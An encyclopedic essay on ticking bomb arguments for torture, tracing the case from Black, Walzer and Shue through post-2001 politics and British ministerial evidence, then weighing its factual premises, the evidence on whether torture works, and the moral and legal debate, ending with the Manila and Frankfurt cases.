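# Ticking bomb arguments and how emergency exceptions become routine

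## The ticking bomb case and the debate after 2001

A ticking bomb case is an imagined case in which torturing a captive is the only way to prevent an imminent mass killing. In the usual version, the police hold a terrorist who refuses to say where in a city he has hidden a bomb that will go off within hours. A ticking bomb argument uses such a case to draw a conclusion about what governments, soldiers or police may do in the real world. Most of these arguments concern interrogational torture, which is used to obtain information rather than to punish, terrorize or extract a confession.

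Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, uses the example of a nuclear bomb in Manhattan to show how quickly the ticking bomb case leads people to accept torture. Almost anyone who hears the case will answer that of course they would torture the man. They can then no longer hold that torture is never permissible, and the question becomes how bad the consequences have to be. In a war against terrorists the possible consequences are very bad, which shifts the balance towards torture. Scheppele, a legal scholar then at Princeton, opposes torture without exception and wrote the article to counter this reasoning, but she grants that the decision seems easy when put this way.

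The ticking bomb case is decades older than the debate that made it famous. In a 1961 magazine article, the American constitutional lawyer Charles Black imagined an atom bomb ticking somewhere in a city while the one man who knew its location sat "grinning and silent" in a police station twenty miles away. Well before 2001, General Albano Harguindeguy, whom Scheppele counts among the chief perpetrators of Argentina's "dirty war", used the case to defend the torture of the regime's opponents. His version had a bomb in an apartment building with two hundred residents, and ten or twenty minutes to find it. Black is the only person Scheppele knows of who used the case and did not end up justifying torture in at least some circumstances.

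### Walzer's politician and Shue's bomb in Paris

Two philosophical versions matter most for what came later, and their authors wanted different things from them.

In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) suggested that a person forced to choose between an important moral principle and a looming disaster might do wrong whichever way he chose. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) applied this suggestion to people who govern in *Political Action*. He used the term "dirty hands" for the predicament of an official who does exactly the right thing, judged by its consequences, but is still guilty of a moral wrong. In his first example, a decent candidate could win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss. Walzer then offered a more dramatic example because he suspected his readers were a little blasé about political deals.

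A politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war he has always opposed. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who "knows or probably knows" where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, although he believes torture is always abominable and said so angrily throughout his election campaign.

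Walzer assumes that the order was right and asks about the moral standing of the politician who gave it. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, have several ways to deny that he is guilty. They can judge each decision separately, so that a politician who weighed the consequences in good faith has nothing to regret. They can treat moral rules as guidelines that summarize earlier calculations, so that breaking one for good reason is no crime. Or they can say that guilt is useful because people who expect to feel it will be slow to break rules. Walzer replies that a man who thinks his guilt is merely useful has no reason to believe he is guilty, and will probably stop feeling it. Walzer himself holds that the rule against torture still stands after the politician has overridden it. The politician has therefore committed a crime, and his willingness to admit it is the only evidence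 he can give that he is a good man.

Later users of the case tend to leave out Walzer's view of punishment. He permits the torture, but he would also like officials with dirty hands to be punished, and he compares them to someone who breaks a law in civil disobedience and then accepts the punishment. The moral rule still binds the official, but people do not usually enforce such rules against someone who acts for the state, and Walzer sees no authority, short of the priest and the confessional, that could impose the penalty.

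The emergency in Walzer's 1973 article is also fairly modest. Several apartment buildings are at risk, and the prisoner only probably has the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that Walzer later allowed deep moral constraints to be overridden only in conditions approaching catastrophe, which he called supreme emergency, and that the 1973 case is far less extreme.

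Henry Shue's essay "Torture" appeared five years later in the same journal, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and raised the stakes. The Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009) quotes the passage, in which a fanatic who would rather die than cooperate has set a nuclear bomb to explode in the middle of Paris. Nobody can evacuate the city in time, or even move its works of art to safety, and "the only hope of preventing tragedy is to torture the perpetrator" until he reveals where he hid the bomb, so that someone can disarm it.

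Shue granted that interrogational torture might be justified in a case like that, but he pointed out how little it resembles a choice that anyone actually faces. In the example, the prisoner did plant the device, he is not a disturbed person making a last bid for attention, and the bomb will work. Shue concluded, in a passage reprinted by Common Dreams (2009), that the difference between such concocted situations and real ones is a further reason to keep the existing prohibitions and to strengthen them "by making torture an international crime". Scheppele summarizes his objection to torture in general: the victim is wholly in the torturer's power, so torture violates the principle that one must never attack the defenceless, even in combat.

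The best-known philosophical version of the ticking bomb comes from Shue's 1978 essay, which argues for a stricter ban. Some opponents of torture still think Shue gave away too much. Charles Fried, in *Heaven*, complains that Shue opens a door in theory and then "locks this theoretical door with a practical key", meaning all the things that interrogators could not know in practice. If torture is wrong only because certainty is impossible to get, somebody will always claim to be certain. Fried holds that torture is wrong whatever it would prevent. In 1978 he had written that a catastrophe could be so extreme that right and wrong no longer applied, but he now says flatly that he was mistaken. He and Shue disagree mainly about what a defender of the ban should say if the imagined facts ever came true. Fried has to let the bomb go off, while Shue can avoid that only by making his ban depend on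 facts about the world and about institutions, which he has to show are true.

### What the law forbids

The main treaty is the United Nations Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment, adopted in December 1984. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for purposes such as obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation or coercion, or discrimination of any kind. Interrogational torture clearly fits this definition because obtaining information is the first purpose listed. A public official must also inflict the pain, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce in it. A gangster who burns a rival with cigarettes on his own account therefore commits a serious crime but not torture under the treaty, whereas a police chief who lets it happen in his cells may well be implicated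 in torture. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

Article 2 of the Convention makes the prohibition of torture absolute. Its second paragraph provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and it lists war, the threat of war, internal political instability and "any other public emergency" as examples. Governments may suspend many other rights in an emergency, so the states that joined the Convention made a deliberate choice when they rejected this justification for torture in advance.

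The refusal to allow torture has a long history. The Lieber Code, the rules of war that Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, permitted a great deal of killing out of military necessity but excluded "torture to extort confessions". Francis Lieber, who wrote the code, told his students at Columbia that the whole world would condemn torturing an enemy even to extract an important secret. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld traces the modern form of the ban to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which bases it on the equal dignity of all human beings. In 1975 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration specifically against torture. Mayerfeld also says that people who want an exception for fighting terrorism always appeal to the ticking bomb.

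A ban without exceptions makes the definition of torture very important, since a government that cannot justify torture can still deny that its methods are torture. For a long time such a denial made little difference, because the human rights treaties forbade both torture and "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", and a court could find against a government without deciding which had occurred. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that British forces in Northern Ireland had acted unlawfully by using hooding, wall-standing, loud noise and the deprivation of sleep, food and water, although it classed these methods as inhuman and degrading treatment rather than torture.

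United States law distinguished torture from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1990, it attached an understanding that torture requires specific intent to inflict severe pain, and that mental suffering counts only if it is prolonged mental harm from one of a few listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. A 1994 statute made torture by officials abroad a crime, punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by death or life imprisonment if the victim dies. It did not criminalize cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Scheppele argues that this omission later allowed lawyers in the George W. Bush administration to limit torture to a few banned practices and classify everything else as "not torture".

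### From seminar rooms to politics

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost three thousand people and made a plot to destroy part of a city seem plausible. Dissent's *The Debate on Torture* dates the argument over torturing suspects for information about future attacks to shortly afterwards. Within a year or so, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz had built a book chapter around the ticking bomb and proposed that judges issue warrants for torture. In other versions of the case, the theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain put the bomb in an elementary school, and the judge Richard Posner imagined a terrorist with a suitcase full of smallpox. The television series *24* dramatized the case through its hero, Jack Bauer.

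Politicians also used the ticking bomb argument. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *DOJ Oversight* (2005) is the printed record of a hearing on 8 June 2004, a few weeks after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had become public. Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, said he wanted to add a note of balance. According to The Hill's *Schumer on torture 2004*, he told the hearing that very few people in America would say "torture should never, ever be used" with thousands of lives at stake. He asked his colleagues to imagine that a nuclear bomb was hidden in an American city and that they believed torture, "fairly severe maybe", would give them a chance of finding it. His example drops the certainty of Shue's, in which torture is the one thing that will save Paris.

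In January 2005 Tom Ridge, the outgoing Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated to the BBC that the United States did not condone torture to extract information from terrorists, but said that "it could happen" under an "extreme set" of circumstances, such as a nuclear threat. The Daily Star's *US should not rule out torture* (2005) reported his remarks and a spokesman's protest that he had not been approving of torture. The protest has some merit, because Ridge was predicting what frightened people would do, and three years later JURIST's *Former Homeland Security chief calls waterboarding torture* (2008) recorded that he had "no doubt" that waterboarding was torture. The CIA was already running its secret interrogation programme when Ridge and the senator spoke, but neither man's remark shows that the hypothetical caused any American policy. The remarks do show that by 2005 a senator of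 one party and a cabinet member of the other could treat the exception as common sense.

The British examples are later and better documented, and they concern a different kind of decision. Since 2010 the British government has had written guidance for intelligence officers who deal with prisoners in foreign hands. An officer who sees a serious risk that a foreign service will torture someone, and cannot reduce that risk, has to drop the operation or refer it to a minister. A minister may not lawfully approve an action that he knows or believes will lead to torture, but the guidance left ministers free to decide when there was only a serious risk of it.

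Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked four of them what they would do with that freedom, and published their answers in *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018). Theresa May, then Home Secretary, said in May 2016 that her instinct was to refuse, but that "you're always balancing risks"; the Committee supplied the phrase "ticking bomb" to explain her hesitation. A month later the Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, described such a scenario unprompted. If he learned of a weapon of mass destruction in the capital of a state known to use torture regularly, and could tell that state where to find the suspects, he said he would have to judge whether their human rights outweighed those of the possibly thousands of people in danger. Amber Rudd, May's successor, thought in 2017 that considering each such case individually struck "the right balance". Only Boris Johnson, who followed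 Hammond, called the prohibition absolute and said there could be "no quibbling" about it.

Hammond also said that no such case had ever reached him, and the Secret Intelligence Service told the Committee that it had never asked a minister to approve an operation carrying a serious risk of torture. Officials had applied the guidance 2,304 times between 2013 and 2016. This evidence therefore includes no actual ticking bomb case. The scenario served to explain why ministers should keep their discretion, which covered all cases that might reach them, whether or not they involved a bomb. The Committee found "dangerous ambiguities" in the guidance.

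### The questions that remain

One question is whether a judgement about the imagined case, in which every fact is stipulated, supports any conclusion about what officials may do to a real prisoner who might know nothing.

Someone could accept the argument for torture in a single extreme case and still doubt that the permission would stay limited to that case. An emergency exception is a permission to break a rule, justified by an emergency and meant to end with it. Whether such exceptions do end is as much a historical question as a philosophical one, and Israel and the United States both have long records on torture.

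Ticking bomb arguments could also be made about a new kind of victim, the emulated subject. A whole-brain emulation is a computer system that reproduces the causal structure of a particular brain, or of brains in general, at some chosen level of detail. An emulated subject is a whole-brain emulation that is used in research and may be able to suffer. Suppose a laboratory claimed that painful experiments on emulated subjects were the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. The claim would have the same structure as Shue's example, in which a grave harm is the only way to stop a disaster. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any conclusion about such a laboratory rests on analogy with the treatment of human prisoners. The analogy is weakest in law, because Article 1 protects "a person" and no court has yet had to decide whether an emulation could be one.

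## The argument premise by premise

Written out in full, the ticking bomb argument has seven premises:

1. There is a bomb, and it will soon go off and kill many people.
2. The captive is one of the people responsible for it.
3. He knows where it is.
4. Under torture he will tell the truth.
5. He will tell it early enough for someone to disarm the bomb.
6. Nothing short of torture would save the people in danger.
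7. Saving them outweighs the wrong of torturing him.

If all seven premises are true, the police may torture the captive. The seventh is a moral judgement, but the first six are factual claims about one captive on one day, and police officers with a real captive could be wrong about any of them.

### The bomb and the captive

Scheppele doubts that interrogators would often know that a bomb exists. In a passage that Mayerfeld quotes, she writes that a real interrogator is far more likely to have vague and general information, which tempts him to use torture to learn whether there is a threat at all. Some people cite the case of Abdul Hakim Murad as a real ticking bomb. The Philippine police tortured him in 1995 after finding a bomb factory in his Manila apartment. Spagnoli (2009), in *The Little Door to Hell*, quotes a New York Times report that the police needed more than a month to extract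 a plan to blow up eleven airliners. The plan surprised the police, who had not been trying to stop an attack they knew about. Mayerfeld says that no counter-terrorist campaign has produced a verified report of a ticking bomb case or anything close to one.

*The Truth about Torture*, an essay in the Washington Examiner, counters that security forces often catch terrorists who have just set a car bomb or sent a suicide bomber to a coffee shop, and that the Israelis face the problem often enough to have a term for it. Such emergencies do happen, but having a term for them does not show that the interrogators knew whom they were holding, or that torture revealed where the attack would happen.

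Another difficulty is knowing whether the captive is the right person. Mayerfeld argues that nobody may torture a suspect without full certainty that he took part in the attack and is withholding what would stop it. He considers proof beyond reasonable doubt insufficient, because courts that apply this standard still convict innocent people after fair trials, and captors with only a few hours cannot hold a trial anyway. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replies in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* that all defensive harm carries a risk of harming the innocent. A policeman who shoots an apparent gunman, for example, may have the wrong man. McMahan grants that the risk is usually much greater with torture, but considers this a difference of degree. Mayerfeld's standard would rule out most police shootings if applied to killing, so he needs a reason to treat torture differently.

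The captive must also know where the bomb is. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the Japanese secret police tortured Marcus McDilda, a captured American fighter pilot, to find out how many atomic bombs the United States had and which cities it would hit next. McDilda knew nothing and told them so. Under further torture he said that there were a hundred bombs and that Tokyo and Kyoto were the next targets. The next bomb fell on Nagasaki. His interrogators were right that another atomic bomb was coming, but they could not tell whether he was ignorant or refusing to talk. Spagnoli points out that people who know nothing are likely to be tortured the longest, since they have nothing to say that would end it.

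Defenders of torture can answer that some captives plainly do know. McMahan includes an accomplice who did not plant the bomb but knows where it is, because his silence makes him responsible too. The Australian lawyers Mirko Bagaric and Julie Clarke go much further and would sometimes allow the torture of innocent people who merely know of the threat. O'Rourke, Chaudhri and Nyland observe in *Torture, Slippery Slopes, Intellectual Apologists, and Ticking Bombs* that this concession undermines Bagaric and Clarke's own claim that torture could stay confined to special circumstances. It also drops the premise that the captive is guilty, since a passer-by who saw the bomb and is too frightened to talk could be tortured.

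### Whether torture produces true answers

John Yoo, one of the government lawyers who advised the Bush administration that its interrogation methods were legal, thought it was settled that they worked. Inside Story quotes him as saying "It works, we know it does", a claim he based on what the CIA and the vice-president had said.

Nobody can directly test whether torture works. An ethical experiment needs volunteers who are free to leave, and governments that have tortured on a large scale have not published systematic records. The legal scholar Gregg Bloche concluded that science cannot establish whether torture works better than lawful interrogation. *Torturing Without a Parachute*, a reply published by the Texas Law Review, objects that by this standard we would not know whether parachutes work, because nobody has run a controlled trial of them. Geologists and epidemiologists learn a great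 deal without such trials, and so can people who study interrogation.

Much of the evidence on whether torture works is historical. Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy*, the most thorough survey, concludes that organized torture produces poor information, sweeps up many innocent people and damages the organizations that use it, and that time pressure makes all of this worse. Rejali accepts that torture sometimes turns up something useful, as do O'Rourke and colleagues, who cite the Gestapo in occupied France and the French army in Algeria as failures. An E-International Relations essay treats Algeria as evidence that torture works, because French accounts of the war admit that it was productive. These readings are compatible if French interrogators got true information from some prisoners while their methods drove other Algerians to join the resistance.

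Newer studies try to count how often torture produces accurate information. The sociologist Christopher Einolf studied people whom Saddam Hussein's government had tortured in Iraq. Of the 31 who said they had worked against the regime, 12 (39 per cent) said that under torture they had given accurate information about their activities. That is too many to claim that torture never works. But the figure leaves out the false statements that came with the true ones, and the people who had no secrets to give.

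The political scientist Ron Hassner studied the records of the Spanish Inquisition in Toledo, which interrogated 1,046 people between 1575 and 1610. It obtained confessions from 42 per cent of the people it did not torture and 29 per cent of those it did. The inquisitors may have reserved torture for people who had already refused to confess, so the comparison does not show that torture made confession less likely. Hassner thinks torture can yield modest intelligence, useful at best to corroborate other sources, but only when a large bureaucracy tortures thousands of people whether or not they are guilty. The ticking bomb case calls for quick, improvised torture, which he does not expect to succeed.

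Laboratory work has to use much milder pain. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which volunteers exposed to painfully cold water could give an opponent true information, false information or a mixture. They were more likely to give false information when in pain, and the effect grew as the experimenters lowered the temperature from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 1. The volunteers had no cause to protect and could stop when they liked, so we can infer little from the result about how a committed bomber would behave.

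The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara points out that extreme pain, cold, fear and loss of sleep impair memory and thought, so a torturer damages the faculties he relies on. Bloche objected that the experiments behind this claim were far milder than what the CIA did, and that a stronger motive to talk might outweigh the damage to memory. *Torturing Without a Parachute* answers that harsher stress probably does more damage, and that anyone who contradicts so much evidence needs strong evidence of their own. This reply seems right for long interrogations about networks and past meetings, but it matters less in the ticking bomb case, because a man who hid a bomb this morning has only one simple fact to remember.

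The more serious problem in that case is recognizing a true answer. *Torturing Without a Parachute* cites experiments by Aldert Vrij and colleagues as showing that interrogators cannot detect lies from what people say or how they behave. The captive, for his part, has little reason to believe that talking will end the pain, because if he gives something up, his captors may conclude that he has more to tell. Economists and political scientists, including Schiemann, have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

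The argument assumes that this captive will tell the truth under torture, and nothing in the historical or experimental research would let an interrogator predict that with confidence. Opponents can therefore challenge the premise without claiming that torture never works, which is more than they can show.

### Time and alternatives

The best reply to these doubts is that a bomb's location can be checked. If the police find nothing at the address, they can torture the captive again. He knows this, so he has less reason to lie than someone asked for the names of his friends.

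Checking the captive's answers takes time, and he only has to hold out until the bomb explodes. A false address on the far side of the city may use up the time left. If the police have days instead of hours, they can check several answers, but they can also search, evacuate, trace his telephone and question him in the ordinary way. A short deadline makes it more likely that nothing else would work, but less likely that torture would work in time.

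Ordinary questioning has quite a good record. *Torturing Without a Parachute* reviews work by Laurence Alison and colleagues, who analysed 418 video recordings of interviews with 29 terrorist suspects. Interviewers who used a patient, respectful method called motivational interviewing got better results than those who showed even slight hostility. Another study tested the technique of Hanns Scharff, a friendly and successful Luftwaffe interrogator in the Second World War. His technique drew out more new information than the direct questioning American interrogators commonly use, and the people questioned underestimated how much they had revealed. A defender of torture can fairly reply that neither study compared these methods with torture or set a time limit on the interviews. Still, the studies raise the burden of proof on anyone who claims that torture is the only option left.

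### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose that each of the six factual conditions has a probability of 0.8, and that they are independent, so that whether one holds makes no difference to the chance of another. The probability that all six hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

An official who is fairly confident of each premise should therefore expect at least one to be false about three times in four. If each premise has a probability of 0.5, the chance that all six are true is one in 64.

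The number of people the police would torture for each bomb found is 1 divided by that probability, counting only bombs that could not have been found without torture. It is about 3.8 people at 0.8 and 64 at 0.5, and 32 of those 64 had nothing to do with any bomb.

The figure of 0.8 seems too high. *Torturing Without a Parachute* reports that the CIA wrongly held 26 of its 119 detainees under its own rules, so about 78 per cent met the agency's standard for detention. Knowing where a particular bomb is would be a far stricter test. The probability is lower still if few suspects have such knowledge. If one suspect in a thousand knows about a bomb, and interrogators judge each suspect correctly 95 per cent of the time, they will probably pick out the one who knows, but also about fifty who do not. The chance that any given person they pick has the information is then about 2 per cent.

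The conditions are not independent, because nobody can know where a bomb is if there is no bomb. We can account for this by estimating each probability assuming that all the earlier conditions hold. Six such estimates of 0.8 still multiply to 0.26, with no need for independence. But if each 0.8 is estimated separately, without that assumption, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if all the failures fall in the same cases, and 0 if they are spread out so that at least one condition fails in every case.

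In real cases, the chance that all the premises are true can be higher or lower than simple multiplication suggests. A single informer may have told the police that there is a bomb, that this man planted it and that he knows where it is. These three premises are true together if the informer is honest and false together if he is lying, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. An official who counts them as three separate grounds for confidence has only one. The deadline has the opposite effect, because it makes one premise more likely and another less likely.

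Low odds do not defeat the argument for someone who weighs only lives saved against suffering inflicted. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a one in 64 chance of stopping it still saves more than 1,500 lives on average. If it would kill a million, a one in 10,000 chance saves 100. Someone who reasons this way will keep approving torture as the evidence gets weaker, provided that the imagined bomb gets bigger. Anyone who wants to allow torture only when the evidence is strong needs a reason other than the number of lives.

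### Numbers, guilt and the wrong that remains

McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, shows the problem with judging torture only by comparing harms. Suppose the terrorist would break much sooner if the police tortured his small child in front of him, and that this would cause less suffering overall. If the only question is which outcome is less bad, the police may have to torture the child. McMahan thinks this would clearly be wrong, although he believes most people would accept it if the stakes were high enough. A defender of the premise can require that the harm prevented be *substantially* greater than the harm done. But nobody can say how much greater it must be, so in practice the requirement rules out very little.

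McMahan bases the permission on guilt instead. He calls a person liable to a harm if that person is responsible for a wrongful threat and the harm is a necessary and proportionate way to stop it. Harming a liable person does not wrong him. McMahan's example is a terrorist who has ordered his men to torture one innocent person at an unknown location. He thinks the police may torture the terrorist to learn the location, even if they have to hurt him more than his men would hurt their victim. The terrorist has made it unavoidable that somebody will suffer, so in justice it should be him. McMahan does not mean that the terrorist deserves torture, and he finds the idea that anyone could deserve it repellent.

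This account also explains why some mistakes are worse than others. In one of McMahan's cases, the police know that an attack is coming but have seized a man who turns out not to be a terrorist. In another, they hold a man whom independent witnesses filmed throwing a grenade into a school bus, but there is no further plot. Torturing either man achieves nothing, but McMahan thinks torturing the innocent man is a far graver wrong.

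McMahan's theory replaces only the seventh premise, and it makes the factual premises more important. He defines liability so that nobody is liable to a harm that cannot avert the threat. Even a guilty captive is therefore not liable to torture if it would not make him tell the truth in time. McMahan concedes that this holds for the man who attacked the school bus, but adds that the man may be in no position to complain, because his crimes made the suspicion reasonable.

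Other philosophers deny that a person's guilt can remove the wrong of torturing him. David Sussman, whom McMahan quotes at length, argues that torture differs from killing or maiming because it turns the victim's agency against him. The victim experiences himself as "helpless yet complicit" in his own violation. If Sussman is right, perhaps nobody can forfeit the right not to be tortured. A catastrophe might still override that right, but the torturer would wrong his victim even then, much as Walzer's politician is guilty of a crime after giving the correct order. Sussman reserves judgement on whether torture is absolutely impermissible, but Ben Juratowitch and Mayerfeld conclude that it is always wrong.

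McMahan replies that the terrorist can end his ordeal by revealing the bomb, which he is morally required to do anyway. If he freely refuses, he can hardly complain of becoming an accomplice against himself. McMahan also imagines a device that causes crippling pain at a distance. If the only ways to stop a man from killing a child were to shoot him or to use the device on him for a quarter of an hour, using the device would surely be better. But McMahan recognizes that this example does not answer Sussman's point about interrogation, because disabling pain does not work through the victim's will. And the reply that the captive can stop the torture himself holds only if he has the information, which McDilda did not. For a captive who is certainly guilty and certainly informed, the disagreement is about whether there are some things a person cannot forfeit whatever he has done, and neither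 side has an argument that the other must accept.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who accepts the ticking bomb argument might conclude that absolutism (the view that torture is wrong whatever the consequences) is false, that the police may torture a particular captive, or that the law should permit torture in such cases. Each conclusion needs more support than the one before.

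Absolutism is false if torture would be permissible were all six factual premises true, even if none of them ever has been. *A Defense of Torture* (Allhoff 2005) gives the most systematic version of this argument. Allhoff argues that torture is permissible in the imagined case whichever moral theory is correct, because every plausible theory permits it. Utilitarians will permit it because it produces the most happiness. People who want to minimize violations of rights will accept one violation to prevent thousands, and a virtuous person will choose the less vicious of two vicious acts. He argues that social contract theories can also permit torture, as can views that have no single master principle.

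That leaves the followers of Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Allhoff agrees that Kantianism forbids torturing the terrorist, but he argues that the torture is obviously permissible and that Kantianism is therefore false. He says he is more confident that the torture is permissible than he is of any moral theory.

This will not persuade absolutists who do not share the judgement, such as Fried, who would let the bomb go off. Allhoff admits that he can only throw up his hands "in exasperation" at such a person. McMahan has arguments that do not depend on the ticking bomb case. Most people who call torture absolutely wrong accept that killing can sometimes be right, so they have to explain the difference. They must also explain why inflicting pain just below the threshold for torture can sometimes be justified, but inflicting pain just above it never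 can.

Even if Allhoff's argument succeeds, it refutes only absolutists who think torture is wrong in every possible world. Mayerfeld distinguishes them from people who think it is always wrong in this world, or in every case we can realistically imagine. Mayerfeld could accept Allhoff's whole argument and still oppose every act of torture that anyone will ever commit. Allhoff's conditions are sufficient for permissible torture and may not be necessary, so he calls the imagined case "completely silent" about cases that don't meet them. He says that it gives no licence to the interrogators at Guantánamo, though he suspects that some real cases of justified torture will occur.

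The police can justify torturing an actual captive only if all six factual premises are true of him and either the seventh premise or McMahan's claim about liability is also true. Some philosophers would accept reasonable belief in place of truth. McMahan calls an act subjectively permissible when it would be right if the agent's reasonable beliefs were true. But the police would still need reasonable beliefs about the bomb, the man, his knowledge, his honesty under torture, the time left and the lack of alternatives, and Allhoff's argument does not supply any of them.

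The case for a law permitting torture needs an eighth premise, that officials would use the permission almost only when the other seven were true. McMahan thinks they would not. Officials would judge their own cases, and those with unjust aims would plead necessity whenever torture was convenient. Even decent officials would be tempted to see a justification where there was none, and states would shield their own torturers from punishment. Regular torture also requires trained torturers, while a single desperate act does not. McMahan therefore wants an absolute ban in domestic and international law, although he thinks torture is occasionally morally permissible and even required. He thinks preventing the torture of innocent people matters far more than protecting the rare official who tortures justifiably, who should perhaps hope for leniency in court at best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of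 Philosophy lists Tibor Machan and Seumas Miller as holding the same combination of views.

This position is consistent, since laws often forbid acts that are harmless or even right in unusual cases. But it depends on people keeping the moral question separate from the legal one, and they often fail to. *The Truth about Torture* moves from the imagined bomb to the claim that a single case "establishes the principle". In an interview reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service as *Can Torture Ever Be Moral?*, McMahan said he worried "very much" that his own concession would be used to excuse immoral torture. He recalled Shue's story about two American agents who had tortured people and who thanked Shue for his 1978 essay.

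## What imagined cases add and leave out

Shue (2006) returned to his example of a bomb hidden in Paris almost thirty years after introducing it. In *Torture in Dreamland*, he tried to explain why an example that convinces so many people is such a poor guide to the treatment of real prisoners. He blamed idealization, which adds favourable features that reality lacks, and abstraction, which removes unfavourable features that reality has. A hotel owner idealizes his beach if he promises permanent sunshine, and abstracts from it if he crops the building site next door out of the photograph.

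The ticking bomb case leaves out the institution behind the torturer, including its training and staff. It also idealizes the captive and the results of torturing him.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had already drawn the same distinction in the 1980s, although she viewed abstraction more favourably than Shue does. Every argument leaves something out, which does no harm if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. An argument that ignores the colour of captives' hair still applies to all of them, but one that assumes something false about captives applies only where the assumption happens to be true.

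### Three idealizations

The first of Shue's three idealizations is that the police have the right man. He is the bomber, not someone with a similar name or someone an informer denounced for money. This assumption covers two premises of the argument, that the captive is responsible for the bomb and that he knows where it is.

People who lack this certainty may rely on prejudice instead. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* describes an experiment about a driver who refused to identify himself after police stopped him for a traffic violation. The researchers asked Americans whether they approved of interrogating him with tactics that inflicted severe pain. They randomly varied his name between William Shaw, Hector Gonzalez and Ahmad Nazari. People who read about Nazari were much more willing to let the government torture him, although a traffic violation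 is no evidence of terrorism whatever the driver's name.

The second idealization is that the captive talks soon after the torture begins and tells the truth. He doesn't faint, die under interrogation or send the police to the wrong place. Ron Hassner, who studied the Toledo Inquisition, argues in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) that when torture has produced information, it has taken weeks or months. Interrogators escalate, pause, wait for isolation and dread to wear the captive down, and then compare what they hear with other sources. The public expects much faster results. Of the 701 Americans who gave Hassner a specific estimate, 87 per cent thought that waterboarding would produce useful information in less than a week.

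Shue's third idealization is that the case is rare and isolated. The police torture one man on one evening, and nobody else is tortured because of it. None of the argument's seven premises includes this assumption, since they all concern the bomb, the captive and the people he threatens. Readers add it without noticing. Someone who says that of course they would torture the bomber is picturing a single act, and might answer differently if the torturer were going to keep his job and interrogate other prisoners.

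The story also conveniently assumes that the captive is the only, or at least the best, source of the information the police need. Shue's list omits this assumption, but Scheppele objects to it.

### Exceptional cases and imaginary ones

The weaker of Shue's two claims about policy is that a government should not base a general policy on exceptional cases. This would be true even if a genuine ticking bomb turned up every twenty years. A father who has been drinking may be right to drive his dying child to hospital when no ambulance can come, but no sensible legislator would base drink-driving laws on his case. The risk that other drunk drivers would abuse an exception is reason enough to leave it out of the law and let a court show mercy.

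The stronger claim is that a government should not prepare its institutions for purely imaginary cases, either by training interrogators in torture or by drafting a procedure for authorizing it. Shue had hinted at this in 1978, when he adapted the legal saying that hard cases make bad law to suggest that artificial cases make bad ethics.

The stronger claim needs more defence, because governments regularly prepare for imaginary disasters and are often right to. The United States keeps a stockpile of smallpox vaccine, although the disease was eradicated decades ago. If that is sensible, the fact that nobody has ever faced a ticking bomb is not by itself a reason not to prepare for one. Shue has to add that preparing to torture, unlike storing vaccine, does serious harm in itself. This claim about institutions depends on what he says about abstraction.

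Oren Gross, a law professor, replies that catastrophic cases are rare but real, and that it is irresponsible to plan as if they could never happen. His own example is a massive bomb in a busy shopping mall. If he is right, ticking bombs are not imaginary, so Shue's stronger claim does not apply to them. Shue's weaker claim still applies, and Gross more or less accepts it. He would keep the ban absolute, and an official who felt compelled to break it would have to do so openly and face public judgement. Gross and Shue disagree more about whether such emergencies ever happen than about what the law should be.

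### Manila and Frankfurt

Two cases come up repeatedly as evidence that it does. Dershowitz cites Abdul Hakim Murad, the prisoner in Manila who revealed the airliner plot. According to an essay from E-International Relations, the police were torturing him for information about possible threats to the Pope, and he also told them of a plan to fly a small plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. The interrogation lasted 67 days. The police had also seized a laptop containing files on the airliner plot from the Manila apartment, so they had another way to discover it.

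The second case was a kidnapping. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler to his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body by a pond and demanded a million euros from the boy's family, who were bankers. The police watched him collect the ransom, arrested him, and asked him where the boy was, but he gave misleading answers. The deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, Wolfgang Daschner, believed the boy was still alive but in great danger from hunger and cold.

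On the morning of 1 October, Daschner told an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. If the threat failed, the police were to inflict the pain under medical supervision and without causing injury. Daschner's heads of department had repeatedly opposed this, and he overruled them. He wrote a note of his order for the police file. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen said where the boy was, and the police found the body.

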